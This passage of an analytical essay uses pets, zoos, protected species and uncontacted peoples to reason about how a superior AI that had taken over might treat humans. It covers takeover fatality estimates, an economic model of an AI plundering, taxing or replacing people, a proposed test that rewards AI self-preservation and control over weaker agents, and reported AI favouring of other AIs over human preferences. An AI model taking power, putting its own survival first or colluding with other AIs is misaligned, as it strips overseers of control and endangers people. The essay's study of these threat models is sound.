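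This is good evidence that conservation usually helps. It may overstate the benefit somewhat, because researchers are more likely to study well-run projects than neglected ones, and more likely to publish successes. The analysis also covers projects that somebody carried out, so it would seldom include a reserve that exists only on a map, with no rangers.

### Gorillas with doctors

Two levels of protection can be compared among the mountain gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo meet. By 1981 poaching and farming had reduced them to about 250. All of them have since had what Martha Robbins and colleagues call conventional conservation, which means a park, patrols against poachers and projects to help people living nearby. Some groups have had much more protection. Rangers habituated them by visiting every day until they tolerated people.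 Teams now guard each of these groups throughout the day, and vets treat the gorillas for snare wounds, pneumonia and other conditions that might kill them.

In *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (2011), Robbins and colleagues used births and deaths from 1967 to 2008 to compare gorillas habituated to people with unhabituated ones. The habituated gorillas increased by 4.1% a year, while the unhabituated gorillas declined by 0.7% a year. At those rates, 100 habituated gorillas would become about 223 in 20 years, and 100 unhabituated gorillas would become about 87.

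The habituated groups were not chosen at random, so some of the gap could reflect where they lived. But Robbins and colleagues found that chance and differences in habitat and social life explained little of it. They estimated that veterinary care might account for up to 40%, and thought that most of the rest came from having guards close by. Parks and patrols had apparently prevented a collapse, but the population grew only with daily attention to individual animals.

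A census in 2015 and 2016 found 604 mountain gorillas in the Virungas. Another in 2018 counted 459 in and around Bwindi, a forest in Uganda, bringing the total to 1,063. Conservationists have moved mountain gorillas from "critically endangered" to "endangered". Few other animals get this much help, partly because few appeal as much to tourists.

Protection and veterinary care have made these gorillas less wild. A habituated gorilla meets people every day, and a vet may dart it with anaesthetic. It can also catch human diseases. After an outbreak of respiratory illness in Rwanda in 2009, researchers found a human virus in two gorillas that had died. Some of the veterinary care therefore offsets risks that close protection creates.

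Protection also doesn't shield gorillas from each other. Damien Caillaud and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* in 2020 that as the number of groups in one part of the Virungas rose, violent encounters between them became more common, males killed more infants, and the population grew more slowly. To keep every gorilla safe, the keepers would have to separate the groups or control the males, which would make the park more like a zoo. For now they tolerate the violence, as someone who respected the sovereignty of wild animals would.

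### Protecting one owl by shooting another

In 2024 the Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years in Washington, Oregon and California. Barred owls come from the eastern half of North America and spread to the west coast during the twentieth century, possibly helped by the trees that settlers planted across the Great Plains. They are bigger and less fussy about food than the northern spotted owl, a threatened species, and drive it out of the old forests where it lives.

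The shooting does seem to help spotted owls. In an experiment David Wiens and colleagues published in 2021, teams removed 2,485 barred owls from parts of five study areas. Spotted owl numbers there stayed almost level, falling by 0.2% a year. In comparable places where the teams left barred owls alone, spotted owls declined by 12.1% a year, which would halve a population in less than six years.

Animal-welfare groups have sued to stop the cull, and a senator tried to have Congress overturn it, but the Senate voted the proposal down by 72 to 25 in October 2025. Opponents doubt that anyone can keep shooting for long enough, since barred owls will keep arriving, and ask why so many birds should die for living in the wrong place. Supporters reply that without the cull the northern spotted owl will probably disappear, whereas barred owls will still be common. Both sides have a point, but they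 mostly value different things. The cull is well worth doing if the aim is to preserve each species, but it is hard to see how concern for individual owls could justify killing many barred owls to save far fewer spotted owls.

A federal law on migratory birds also protects the barred owl. Killing one is illegal without permission, which the service had to arrange for its plan. The owl's legal protection therefore depends on its keepers, who can allow barred owls to be killed when they decide that a rarer owl needs the space.

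Zoos reason similarly about the animals they breed. In July 2025 the zoo in Nuremberg, Germany, shot 12 healthy Guinea baboons. It had more than 40 in an enclosure built for 25, and they had begun to fight. The zoo had tried contraception without success and had failed to find suitable homes for the surplus. It kept some tissue for research and fed the rest of the bodies to its carnivores. Protesters climbed the fence on the day of the shooting, and animal-rights groups filed criminal complaints because German law forbids killing an animal without reasonable cause.

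The zoo's defence was that it keeps baboons as a reserve in case the wild population collapses, and that the reserve needs a healthy mix of ages and must keep breeding. That is a coherent aim, and overcrowding was making the baboons miserable. But the zoo had bred more baboons than it could house, and the baboons suffered the consequences. Other zoos do the same. In 2014 the head of the European zoo association told the BBC that its members killed between 3,000 and 5,000 animals a year, small ones included, to manage their populations. Copenhagen Zoo had just killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe, because the breeding programme already had enough giraffes with similar genes. It had turned down offers to take him.

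How safe people would be under a superior AI would depend heavily on whether it had committed to protecting individual people or only the human species. An AI that cared only about the survival of the species could meet its commitment by protecting a few thousand well-chosen people, and might consider the rest of the more than eight billion of us surplus, as the zoo did the 12 baboons.

### Do zoo animals live longer?

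A zoo animal that isn't culled gets regular meals, veterinary care and protection from predators. In 2016, Morgane Tidière and colleagues compared zoo and wild populations of more than 50 mammal species and found that the zoo animals generally lived longer in 84% of them.

Small, fast-breeding animals gained the most from living in zoos. Most of them die young in the wild, often because they are eaten, so a cage that keeps predators out adds a lot to their lives. Long-lived, slow-breeding animals that face few dangers in the wild gained less, and some did worse in zoos. Humans are also long-lived and slow to breed, and in rich countries they rarely die young. If the same pattern applied to us, a keeper that offered only safety and food would add less to our lives than to a mouse's, though better medicine could change that.

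Elephants did particularly badly in an earlier study. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (2008), by Ros Clubb and colleagues, compared females in European zoos with two populations elsewhere, leaving out stillbirths and premature births.

| Female elephants | Median lifespan |
|---|---|
| African, born in European zoos | 16.9 years |
| African, Amboseli National Park, Kenya, all deaths | 35.9 years |
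| African, Amboseli, leaving out deaths caused by people | 56.0 years |
| Asian, born in European zoos | 18.9 years |
| Asian, born in captivity and working in Myanmar's timber industry | 41.7 years |

Even with the threat of poachers and angry herders, elephants in Amboseli lived twice as long as those in zoos. The result for the Myanmar elephants is perhaps more surprising, since they have keepers and do heavy work. But they traditionally forage in the forest at night and live among other elephants, so captivity itself may do less harm than confinement in a small space with little to do. Clubb and colleagues suspected that stress and obesity shortened zoo elephants' lives, and found that Asian elephants were more likely to die after a move between zoos.

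The zoo figures use records going back to 1960, and later research found that elephant survival in European and North American zoos had risen over the decades. Still, these were expensive, popular animals whose keepers wanted them to live, and for years the keepers did not know how to keep them alive.

### Leaving people alone

Some governments protect certain human communities by keeping outsiders out, without managing what happens inside the boundary. Only the policy resembles that of a well-run wildlife reserve. The people are as capable as anyone, with their own languages, histories and politics, and many avoid outsiders because they know, or their grandparents knew, that outsiders can harm them.

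For most of the twentieth century, Brazilian government teams left metal tools and other gifts in the forest to draw isolated groups into contact, and disease often killed a large share of those who came. In 1987, after Sydney Possuelo and other officials had repeatedly seen this happen, the government changed its policy. Its agents now look for signs of isolated groups from the air and on the ground, try to keep loggers and miners off the groups' land, and make contact only if a group seeks it or is in grave danger.

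India has a similar policy for North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal. In 1880 a British officer took six Sentinelese to the colonial capital. The two adults soon died, and he sent the four children home with presents. The islanders have usually driven visitors away since then. After the 2004 tsunami, the Indian coast guard sent a helicopter to see whether they had survived, and a man came onto the beach and aimed an arrow at it. Indian law bans outsiders from going near the island. In 2018 an American missionary, John Allen Chau, paid fishermen to take him there anyway, and the islanders killed him.

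These communities have about as much autonomy as any people on Earth. Their welfare is harder to judge. They have no hospitals, but they avoid epidemics of diseases to which they have little immunity. About half of the Nahua people of Peru died within a few years of their first lasting contact with outsiders in the 1980s.

Uncontacted peoples have poor security because they depend on a distant government with other priorities. Survival International, which campaigns for them, counted at least 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries in 2025 and warned that half could disappear within a decade. A campaign group has reason to stress the danger, but loggers, miners and ranchers are moving on to much of this land. Brazil protects some of it only by temporary orders. In 2021, when only two men of the Piripkura people were known to be living in isolation, the government renewed the order protecting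 their land for just six months.

In a 2015 editorial in *Science*, the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued against leaving isolated groups alone. They wrote that small isolated groups are unlikely to last, and that many might choose contact if they knew what it could offer and did not fear being killed. They wanted governments to plan contact carefully and send doctors who would stay long enough to be useful. Survival International and many Indigenous organisations replied that governments have rarely managed this, and that outsiders have no right to make the decision. The record of past contacts strongly supports the critics. But Walker and Hill identified a real difficulty, because nobody can ask isolated people whether they want to be left alone without first disturbing them. Officials have to judge from behaviour, such as pointing arrows at a helicopter, though this is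 clearer than most of the signals a dog gives its owner.

An AI that left humans alone in this way would avoid most of what Sparrow and Francione object to in a pet's life. People would farm, vote and quarrel as they do now, perhaps without knowing that the AI was guarding the boundary around them. But they would have no way to appeal to it if it became careless about protecting them.

In 1996, officials found a man living alone in the forest of Rondônia, in western Brazil. He became known as the Man of the Hole because he dug deep holes. He made it clear that he wanted the officials to leave, and once wounded one of them with an arrow. They withdrew, had the forest around him closed to outsiders, and sometimes left him seeds and tools. He lived there until 2022, when an official found him dead in his hammock. The government had respected his wish to be left alone for 26 years, but settlers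 had apparently killed the rest of his people before that protection began.

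## Why do people keep and protect the weak, and would an AI have those reasons?

Pets, children and protected species are all weaker than their keepers, but somebody also wanted to keep them, which is not true of most creatures in human power. Anyone who uses these three cases to predict how an AI would treat humans has to explain why it would treat them the way an owner treats a dog rather than the way a farmer treats chickens.

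### Which animals count?

Lior Greenspoon and colleagues, most of them at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, estimated in 2023 how much the world's mammals weigh.

| Mammals | Total weight (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Domesticated mammals, including pets | 630 |
| Dogs alone | 20 |
| Cats alone | 2 |
| Humans | 390 |
| Wild mammals in the sea | 40 |
| Wild mammals on land | 20 |

Dogs and cats make up about 3.5% of the weight of domesticated mammals. Nearly all the rest comes from animals people keep for meat, milk, wool or work. Pigs alone weigh about twice as much as all wild land mammals. In 2018, Yinon Bar-On and colleagues measured carbon instead of total weight and found similar proportions, with livestock at about 60% of the mammal total, humans at 36% and wild mammals at 4%. Such estimates are rough. *Circling the drain* puts wildlife at only 1% of vertebrate weight, but its figure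 leaves out birds, amphibians and seals.

Pets look rarer still if we count individual animals. *The relative benefits for environmental sustainability of vegan diets* cites 2018 estimates of 471 million pet dogs and 373 million pet cats. At least 25 billion chickens are alive at any moment, about 30 for every pet dog or cat. Farmers usually slaughter those raised for meat at about six weeks old.

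Protected species are an even more flattering sample, because the species that people wiped out are missing from it. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used the genomes of 139 surviving large species to trace changes in their numbers. It estimates that the abundance and total weight of large animals fell by 92 to 95% over the past 50,000 years, and that the spread of humans explains the timing better than changes in climate do. The original numbers are not known very precisely, as *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* points out, but they clearly fell.

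People keep pigs for pork, which an AI would have no use for. We therefore can't use a count of animals to estimate how likely an AI would be to farm us or treat us well, but the count does rule out the idea that powerful creatures are generally kind to weak ones. Humans under a superior AI would probably have most in common with wild animals, which suffer mainly because others want to use the land they live on.

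### What happened to the horses

Working horses were useful and often well loved, but their numbers in the United States still fell by nearly 90% between 1915 and 1960. The horses that remained were either still useful or belonged to people who happened to love them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this decline in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that a similar collapse in the human population would be the worst thing that has ever happened.

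Part of the fall in horse numbers was fairly gentle, because many owners stopped breeding them. Horses seldom live past 30, so an end to breeding alone could have reduced their numbers this far in 45 years. But other owners sold their horses for slaughter, and in the 1920s a company in Rockford, Illinois, began selling canned horse meat as dog food.

The number of American horses has since risen again, to between six and seven million, and most are now kept for riding, sport or company. As people grew richer, more of them could afford a horse they didn't need. An AI with vast resources might likewise be able to keep humans it didn't need. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even fewer real horses would have survived if people could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper, easier to ride and more affectionate. People who mainly want to ride would probably have chosen the artificial horses.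 It is less clear that someone who loves one particular old mare would have replaced her, and humans would need an AI that felt about them as that owner feels about the mare.

### Why keepers care

People's attachment to pets seems to draw on the same instincts as their attachment to babies. Big eyes, round faces and helplessness make most adults want to look after something, and people have bred dogs that have all three. In 2015 a Japanese team led by Miho Nagasawa reported that when dogs gazed at their owners for a long time, oxytocin, a hormone involved in the bond between mothers and babies, rose in both. Hand-raised wolves did not have this effect on the people who had raised them. The experiment was small, but it fits the idea that dogs trigger a bonding system that evolved for children. An AI has no such system for us to trigger unless somebody builds one, as Geoffrey Hinton hopes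 someone will.

Parents look after their children because of kinship, and the law and neighbours put pressure on parents who don't love their children enough. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) lists moral principles that a superintelligent AI might hold, with the author's confidence in each. Van Belle has little confidence that an AI would favour its makers as family. He also cites research in which current AI models put the preservation of other AI models above human preferences. If AIs did develop family feeling, it might not extend to us. Law and social pressure would work on an AI only if somebody else could punish it.

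People protect species for their beauty, for their usefulness and out of moral concern, and the first two reasons strongly influence where the money goes. An Associated Press analysis found that about half of the roughly $1.2 billion spent on endangered and threatened species in the United States in 2020 went to salmon and steelhead trout, while the Virginia fringed mountain snail got $100. People like to catch and eat salmon and steelhead, and several tribes have treaty rights to them.

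An AI may not share our sense of beauty or find us any more useful than the snail. Moral concern is the most promising of these motives because it doesn't require the weaker party to be beautiful or useful. People have extended it even to octopuses, crabs and lobsters, which a 2022 British law recognises as capable of feeling, partly as a precaution. Van Belle is highly confident that an AI would take a similar precaution with beings whose feelings it was unsure about. He has little confidence that greater minds are kinder, and says there is no empirical evidence for any of his principles. Human behaviour is not very encouraging either, since most people who would hate to hurt an octopus still eat factory-farmed chicken.

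### Would an AI find something better to keep?

Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be a mistake to rely on any of these motives. Their case has three parts, each of which holds even if the one before it is wrong:

1. An AI probably would not have such motives at all.
2. If it did, something other than humans would satisfy them better.
3. If it did want humans, it would want to change them.

They call the wish to preserve nature a "weird contingent drive", meaning that it arose from accidents of human history and that other kinds of minds would be unlikely to share it. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they point out that a chess computer wins without any drive to win, and argue that an AI could likewise learn about the world without being curious about it. They expect an AI to have strange urges of its own.

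Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if an AI enjoyed having interesting minds around, humans would almost never be the most interesting minds it could make from the same matter and energy. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us*, makes a similar argument about usefulness. He thinks one big reason people still keep cows is that nobody yet knows how to rearrange a cow's atoms into something better than a cow. If laboratories learn to grow good meat, the number of cows may fall as the number of horses did. Likewise, an AI that could take humans apart and build better trading partners would have no reason to keep trading with humans.

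This argument is strong against any motive based on a quality, such as being interesting, useful or pretty, because something else could always have more of it. It is weaker against attachment to individuals. Your child is almost certainly not the most interesting person you could live with, but you wouldn't accept a replacement. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI that cared about people in particular would keep them, but they don't expect anyone to build one in the current rush.

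*Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* gives reasons to doubt that an AI with a real urge to preserve us would leave us as we are. People fight for pandas while the giant earwig dies out almost unnoticed, and many would happily get rid of the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The larvae of the screwworm fly eat the flesh of living animals. If we could easily alter the fly so that its victims felt no pain, we probably wouldn't preserve it exactly as it is. In practice, the US government spent decades releasing sterilised flies to wipe out the screwworm. An AI might likewise dislike something about the human mind and breed people who have no music or never feel lonely.

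Keepers often change what they keep, as when people breed pugs for flat faces or neuter cats. But some don't. The keepers of the mountain gorillas let males fight, although they could separate them, and India leaves the people of North Sentinel alone. Some conservationists value wildness itself and would see an improved screwworm as a loss. So whether preservers change a creature depends on whether they value its independence or only certain things about it.

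### Is a little kindness enough?

The best-known reply comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training AI with human feedback. In exchanges with Soares in 2023, he argued that humans might not need an AI to care about them very much. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of that is about $100. People spend far more than that each year on protecting obscure animals, and even on showing respect for gods they don't believe in.

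An AI would give up so little by keeping humans alive because space is so large. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* supposes that an AI wants to spread industry across the stars. The main drawback of keeping humans alive would be a delay at the start, probably of less than a month. Some distant galaxies would move out of reach in that time as the universe expands, but the post estimates the loss at well under a billionth of everything the AI could eventually use. Keeping people only as computer simulations might take a trillionth.

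Even if sparing humans took few of an AI's resources, the AI would have to be willing to give them up. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky notes that the Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would give up that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for us. Yudkowsky compares this to $77.18 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, an amount Arnault does not give to everyone who asks.

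The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is a little unfair, because humans already have the sunlight and would be asking the AI not to take it. Arnault may ignore a stranger's letter asking for $77, but he presumably wouldn't kill the stranger to get $77. Most people would refuse to kill for far more than that, because they have human scruples. Yudkowsky argues that an AI may have none, and the comparison can't settle whether it would.

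Christiano thinks an AI might well have a few reasons to protect the weak. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have seen so far, and they care slightly about what weaker creatures want. Soares and Yudkowsky explain this by listing accidents of human evolution, such as our need to trade favours and our habit of using empathy to understand one another. Christiano replies that a long list of separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke. If many unrelated causes pushed humans towards it, others might push an AI the same way. Preferences also tend to be messy, and a mind with thousands of odd little preferences has many chances of including a kind one.

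Humans are a single example, which can't support much confidence, and we would not be here to discuss this if we had no concern for one another. But Christiano only needs to show that nobody can be nearly certain an AI would have no kindness at all, not that it would be nice.

### The wrong sort of caring

Soares's main answer is that "caring a little" could mean too many things. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, he and Yudkowsky imagine an AI that spends a billionth of its resources on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including the first wish for everyone to die. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous. They use these examples, which are not predictions, to show that few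 kinds of caring would give humans a good life.

Christiano finds this misleading about how kindness normally works. If you try to help someone and they are horrified, you stop and try something else. You can tell that they would rather not be murdered without a perfect theory of their interests. Soares replied that he worried less about people objecting than about them agreeing to one small step after another and ending up somewhere they would never have chosen. But the exchange made him think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep existing humans and warp them rather than kill them.

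Pug owners love their dogs but often miss their trouble breathing, which supports Soares's view. But unlike pugs, humans could explain in detail what is wrong to an AI that understood them. Christiano is therefore right that a keeper that cares about what humans want would avoid most of the disasters on the list. Soares's worry applies much better to a keeper that cares about something close to that, such as whether humans look pleased.

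Even Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would kill billions of people if it took over. An AI fighting a war against another AI, or against us, might kill people to gain a few days, and a very slight concern for them would not stop it. Similarly, many of London's pets were killed in September 1939 even though their owners were fond of them.

Redwood Research's post estimates an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. The chance that such a motive exists and is enough is therefore about 70% (0.85 × 0.8). After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to harm people, the post estimates that about half of humanity would die, with a 25% chance of extinction. The post calls these figures rough guesses. One reader who accepted the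 general reasoning put the chance that the AI would care at all at no more than 10 to 15%. Such a large gap despite that agreement shows how little evidence there is for either estimate.

### Bred, not evolved

Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that there is no reason to expect an AI to want to dominate anyone, because of how AI systems are selected. Natural selection favours creatures that look after themselves and their relatives, which is why humans and gorillas can be so aggressive. But people choose which AI systems to develop and release, much as breeders choose which dogs have puppies. Breeders got rid of dogs that bit people, and companies rush to correct chatbots that behave badly.

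Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety disagrees, and says that competition between companies and between armies is a form of natural selection that will favour selfish systems. Human Progress replies that an animal is domesticated as long as humans control its reproduction, and that humans still control which AIs get made. This is a fair description of the present, but a superior AI could decide for itself what to build next, so it would be more like a dog that had escaped and gone feral. It would have to stay good-tempered after humans had lost control of it.

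The argument also proves less than it seems to. If natural selection made humans aggressive, it also made them love their children and sympathise with strangers. An AI with a different origin might lack both aggression and sympathy. It would then be indifferent to people and could still harm them, as loggers have destroyed many owls' nests without any hostility to owls.

Christiano sees other possible sources of sympathy. AI systems learn by imitating human writing, much of it by kind people, and developers reward them for treating users well. This is probably the best reason to expect an AI to have some concern for humans. But human writing also covers slaughterhouses and conquests, which is why Rise for Animals warns about what AI could learn from us. Developers also face a problem that Charles Darwin noticed in animal breeders. In a passage that Human Progress quotes, he wrote, "Man can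 act only on external and visible characters". Developers can reward an AI for kind behaviour, but can't easily tell whether it cares or has only learned what caring looks like. The good behaviour seen so far has come from AI systems that people can still switch off.

### Humans as taxpayers

An AI that feels no affection for us might still protect us out of self-interest. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) assumes that an AI cares nothing for human welfare, wants as many resources as possible and is too strong for anyone to punish. Thompson argues that it might still treat us tolerably, based on the economist Mancur Olson's old idea about dictators. A ruler, like a bandit who has settled in a valley, has reason to spare the farms, because taking everything this year would leave little to take next year.

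Suppose that an AI could seize goods worth 100 from humans this year, but then only 5 a year, because ruined people produce very little. Or it could tax them 30 every year for ever. The better choice depends on how patient the AI is. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, δ, which is a number between 0 and 1. Goods that arrive next year are worth δ times as much to the AI as the same goods today. In Thompson's model, the AI prefers taxing to seizing everything if

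δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

where S is what it can seize in the first year, s is what it can seize in each later year, and T is the yearly tax. The left side is the future income that seizing everything would cost the AI, and the right side is the extra it would get today. With these invented figures, δ must be at least 70/95, or about 0.74.

Thompson expects a superior AI to be very patient, since it doesn't age and can keep backups of itself. It would therefore tax us rather than plunder us. If this is right, engineers who try to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals could make a powerful one more dangerous. The taxpayers would not have a wonderful life, though. They would get nothing in return for their taxes and could not leave. Thompson accepts that the AI might in effect be a slave-owner, and that it would provide food, healthcare and education only as far as they increased output.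 (Thompson also considers humans who could flee to a rival AI or refuse to produce a surplus, which would give them some bargaining power.)

The model leaves out replacement by machines, which ended the use of working horses. Suppose the AI could also remove the humans and install machines in their place, which would cost 500 in the first year and then bring in 60 a year. The table shows the present value of each choice to the AI.

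| AI's patience (δ) | Seize everything | Tax humans | Replace humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 60 | −440 |
| 0.9 | 145 | 300 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 595 | 3,000 | 5,440 |

An impatient AI would plunder humans, and a moderately patient one would tax them. Patience protects humans in Thompson's model, but a very patient AI would replace them with machines, because it would accept a large expense now for a higher income later. This would not happen if the machines were never worth their cost.

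Thompson gives one reason why an AI might keep human workers even if it were better than them at everything. A brilliant surgeon who is also a fast typist still gains by hiring a secretary, because typing takes time away from surgery. Similarly, an AI might leave mining to humans and spend its own effort on designing spacecraft. But this holds only while the AI has a limited supply of workers. If it can easily build another machine to do the mining, it doesn't have to choose between the two jobs. Human work might also be worth less than the land and energy that humans need to stay alive. Horses could still pull carts after the lorry was invented, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

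Some human rulers who live on oil money have likewise been able to neglect their people's schools and businesses, because their income doesn't depend on their people's work. An AI that ran its own mines and power stations would have even less reason to worry about how productive we were.

### Hoping for the same treatment

A superior AI might one day face something superior to itself. Van Belle suggests this possibility could make it kind to humans, in the hope that its successor would treat it the same way. He calls the idea "recurprocity", a blend of recursion and reciprocity, and rates his confidence in it as high.

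It is unclear why an AI's successor would follow the example of how that AI had treated humans. The successor would have to know about that treatment and care about it. An AI worried about its successor could more sensibly design a loyal one, or not build one. Humans are in the same position now, with power over animals and worries about AI. The argument led Steve Wozniak to feed his dog better, but there is little sign that growing worry about AI has led people to stop factory-farming chickens.

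Some AIs might still find the idea persuasive, particularly if they expected their successors to reason as they did. Van Belle seems too confident, but an AI would give up very little by acting on this motive, so a cautious one might do so even if the chance of it working were small.

### Keeping something you can't replace

Caution could also lead an AI to spare humans. Van Belle, again highly confident, thinks a more advanced mind would hesitate to destroy something it might not be able to recreate. Humans have bodies, and there may be something about tasting a meal or having one's heart broken that a machine can't reproduce. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, similarly argues that an AI about to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now, so it should avoid steps it can't easily reverse. It might be able to bring humans back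 later, but that would take a lot of resources, and the humans would be much less inclined to trust it.

Insurance is a better argument for keeping the weak than the hope of like treatment, because it doesn't depend on anybody else's behaviour. An AI that didn't care about us at all could still have reason not to throw away something unique. But insurance rarely requires keeping much. After smallpox was eradicated, the United States and Russia each kept samples of the virus in a laboratory freezer, partly for future research. The zoo in Nuremberg kept some tissue from the baboons it shot. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI interested in its own history might preserve our brains, or just a digital record of how our atoms were arranged.

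An AI might need living people because it couldn't learn what it wanted from a record. Even then, like a keeper that valued only the species, it would have little reason to keep all of us or to let us run our own affairs. It might also lose interest once it was sure it understood everything about humans, since keeping us in case there was more to learn would no longer justify the resources.

### Testing how an AI treats the weak

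It would help to find out how an AI treats weaker beings before humans are the weaker ones. In *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, IBM researchers Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) propose the Shepherd Test. A shepherd looks after a flock, controls it and sometimes kills some of the animals, and the test would examine how an AI handles a similar mix of care and power. The researchers have not run it yet.

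In the main example, a capable household robot shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that keeps breaking down and a simulated pet that sometimes needs charging. The capable robot gets rewards only for keeping the house clean, safe and efficient, and nobody tells it how to treat the others. The researchers would see whether it frees the cleaning robot when it is stuck and whether it keeps the pet from the charger to save electricity, then ask it to justify what it did.

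Bouneffouf and colleagues score an AI from 0 to 1 on four things: how far it uses the weaker agents for its own ends, how far it controls them, how much it cares for them without direct benefit to itself, and how much priority it gives to its own survival. To pass, it must score well above 0.5 on use, control and self-preservation, and within a middle range on care. Oddly, an AI that was simply kind to the weaker agents would fail. The researchers explain that they are looking for signs of a "dominant cognitive species", which they model on humans, who love their pets and eat their livestock. They also write that an AI that passed would see the danger of domesticating humans and avoid it. Nothing in the scoring ensures this, since a farmer who takes some care of his chickens might also pass.

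The household is a better idea than the pass mark. Researchers could vary how much reward the robot has to give up to charge the pet, and see when it stops helping. That would measure something close to the slight concern that Christiano and Soares disagree about. The results would be hard to interpret, because a sensible robot might ignore the pet because it knows that a simulated pet feels nothing, or help it because it has guessed that someone is watching. And if the robot can only charge the pet or leave it alone, the test wouldn't show whether it would prefer to redesign the pet if it could.

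## Which features of these cases would hold for humans under AI?

How a keeper treats the weak depends partly on its motives, but also on what the weak can do and whether anyone else can intervene. These circumstances are easier to compare than motives. The last column of the table describes humans as they are now, at the start of life under a superior AI.

| Feature | Pets | Children | Adult or collective wards | Protected species | Humans under superior AI |
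|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can speak and bargain | Barely | More each year | Usually | No | Yes |
| Can plan a life | Apparently not | More each year | Usually | Mostly not | Yes |
| Remember self-rule | No | No | Usually | No | Yes, at first |
| Can leave or survive alone | Some could survive, with few places to go | Not when small | Often able to, but not allowed | Yes, while habitat lasts | Could survive at first, with nowhere to go |
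| May close the gap | No | Yes | Some adults recover; for whole peoples the gap was a fiction | No | Only with enhancement, if at all |
| Keeper controls reproduction | Usually | No | Sometimes | In zoos | It could |
| One keeper or many | Many owners | Many parents | Many guardians, but one government per people | A few governments | One AI or several |
| Outsiders can restrain the keeper | Yes, for cruelty | Yes | For adults, yes; for peoples, seldom | Yes, until the law changes | No, except perhaps rival AIs |
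| Weaker side made the stronger | No | No | Sometimes, when children become their parents' guardians | No | Yes |

In the upper rows of the table, humans most resemble adult wards, who can talk and plan, and who remember running their own lives. But outside limits on the keeper's power would protect humans less than they protect a pet hamster.

### Plans, memories and children

A person loses more autonomy by being kept than a dog does, because people can plan their lives. This is the safest conclusion to draw from the table, since it depends on facts about humans and requires no guesses about AI.

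Remembering self-rule would probably lower people's welfare at first, because they would know what they had lost. It might also make them a little more secure, since people who remember running a hospital could run one again if the AI stopped doing it. When the Menominee regained federal recognition, many of them still remembered how things had worked before. Both effects would fade within a few generations.

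Humans lived without AI until very recently, and the ability to survive alone should also make them more secure, but only if they have land, water and energy, all of which a superior AI could control. A spotted owl can feed itself very well in an old forest, but that skill doesn't help it once the forest is gone. Closing the gap in ability between humans and AI would do more for human autonomy, if the AI then treated people as adults, but nobody knows whether humans could close it.

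Keepers have controlled the reproduction of people as well as animals. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution, on the grounds that she was "feeble-minded". Historians now doubt that she had any intellectual disability. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws. Controlling reproduction takes away autonomy immediately. Over generations it could also remove the advantages in the upper rows, because a keeper could breed humans who plan less and cannot cope alone. The direction of this effect is clear, but we don't know whether an AI would want to control human reproduction.

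### Why don't people trade with ants?

Being able to talk and make deals looks like the most useful advantage humans would have over pets. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Katja Grace (2023) argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them, not because ants have nothing to offer. Her argument answers a common objection to the idea that a powerful AI might trade with us, which is that we don't trade with ants. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase pests off crops or check for smoke behind a wall, and people cannot get these services by force.

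Grace estimates the cost of hiring ants to clean floors. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar, so an offer of $5 might tempt them away from foraging. Meat ants take perhaps three weeks to strip a 1.5 kg bandicoot, or about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh about 50 grams, so the colony could clean it for $5 a day, whereas a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

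On this account, people don't hire ants because they can't tell ants what work they want done or what they would give in return. An ant might also forget a deal within five minutes. Even a simple agreement, in which the ants left the kitchen in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden, would suit both sides better than poison. An AI could talk to us, so communication would not be an obstacle.

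One objection is that people can communicate with dogs, at least roughly, and still own them. When a dog stars in a film, its trainer collects the fee and gives the dog a biscuit. People also breed dogs to do jobs that other dogs won't do. Another objection is that ants lack the intelligence for most of these jobs, not just the language, and an AI might find that we can't understand the jobs it needs done. Grace has a fair answer, that useful deals often require very few ideas. For example, the ants in a kitchen would only need to understand "Go over there and we won't kill you."

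But that deal is a threat, and if the ants believed it, the householder would not need to put out any honey. Language makes it easier to threaten as well as to trade. The ants might reply that poison costs $20 and that they will leave for $1, and a sensible householder might pay. Another would call it extortion and buy the poison. Talking can help both sides avoid a fight, but it does not determine how they divide the benefit of avoiding it.

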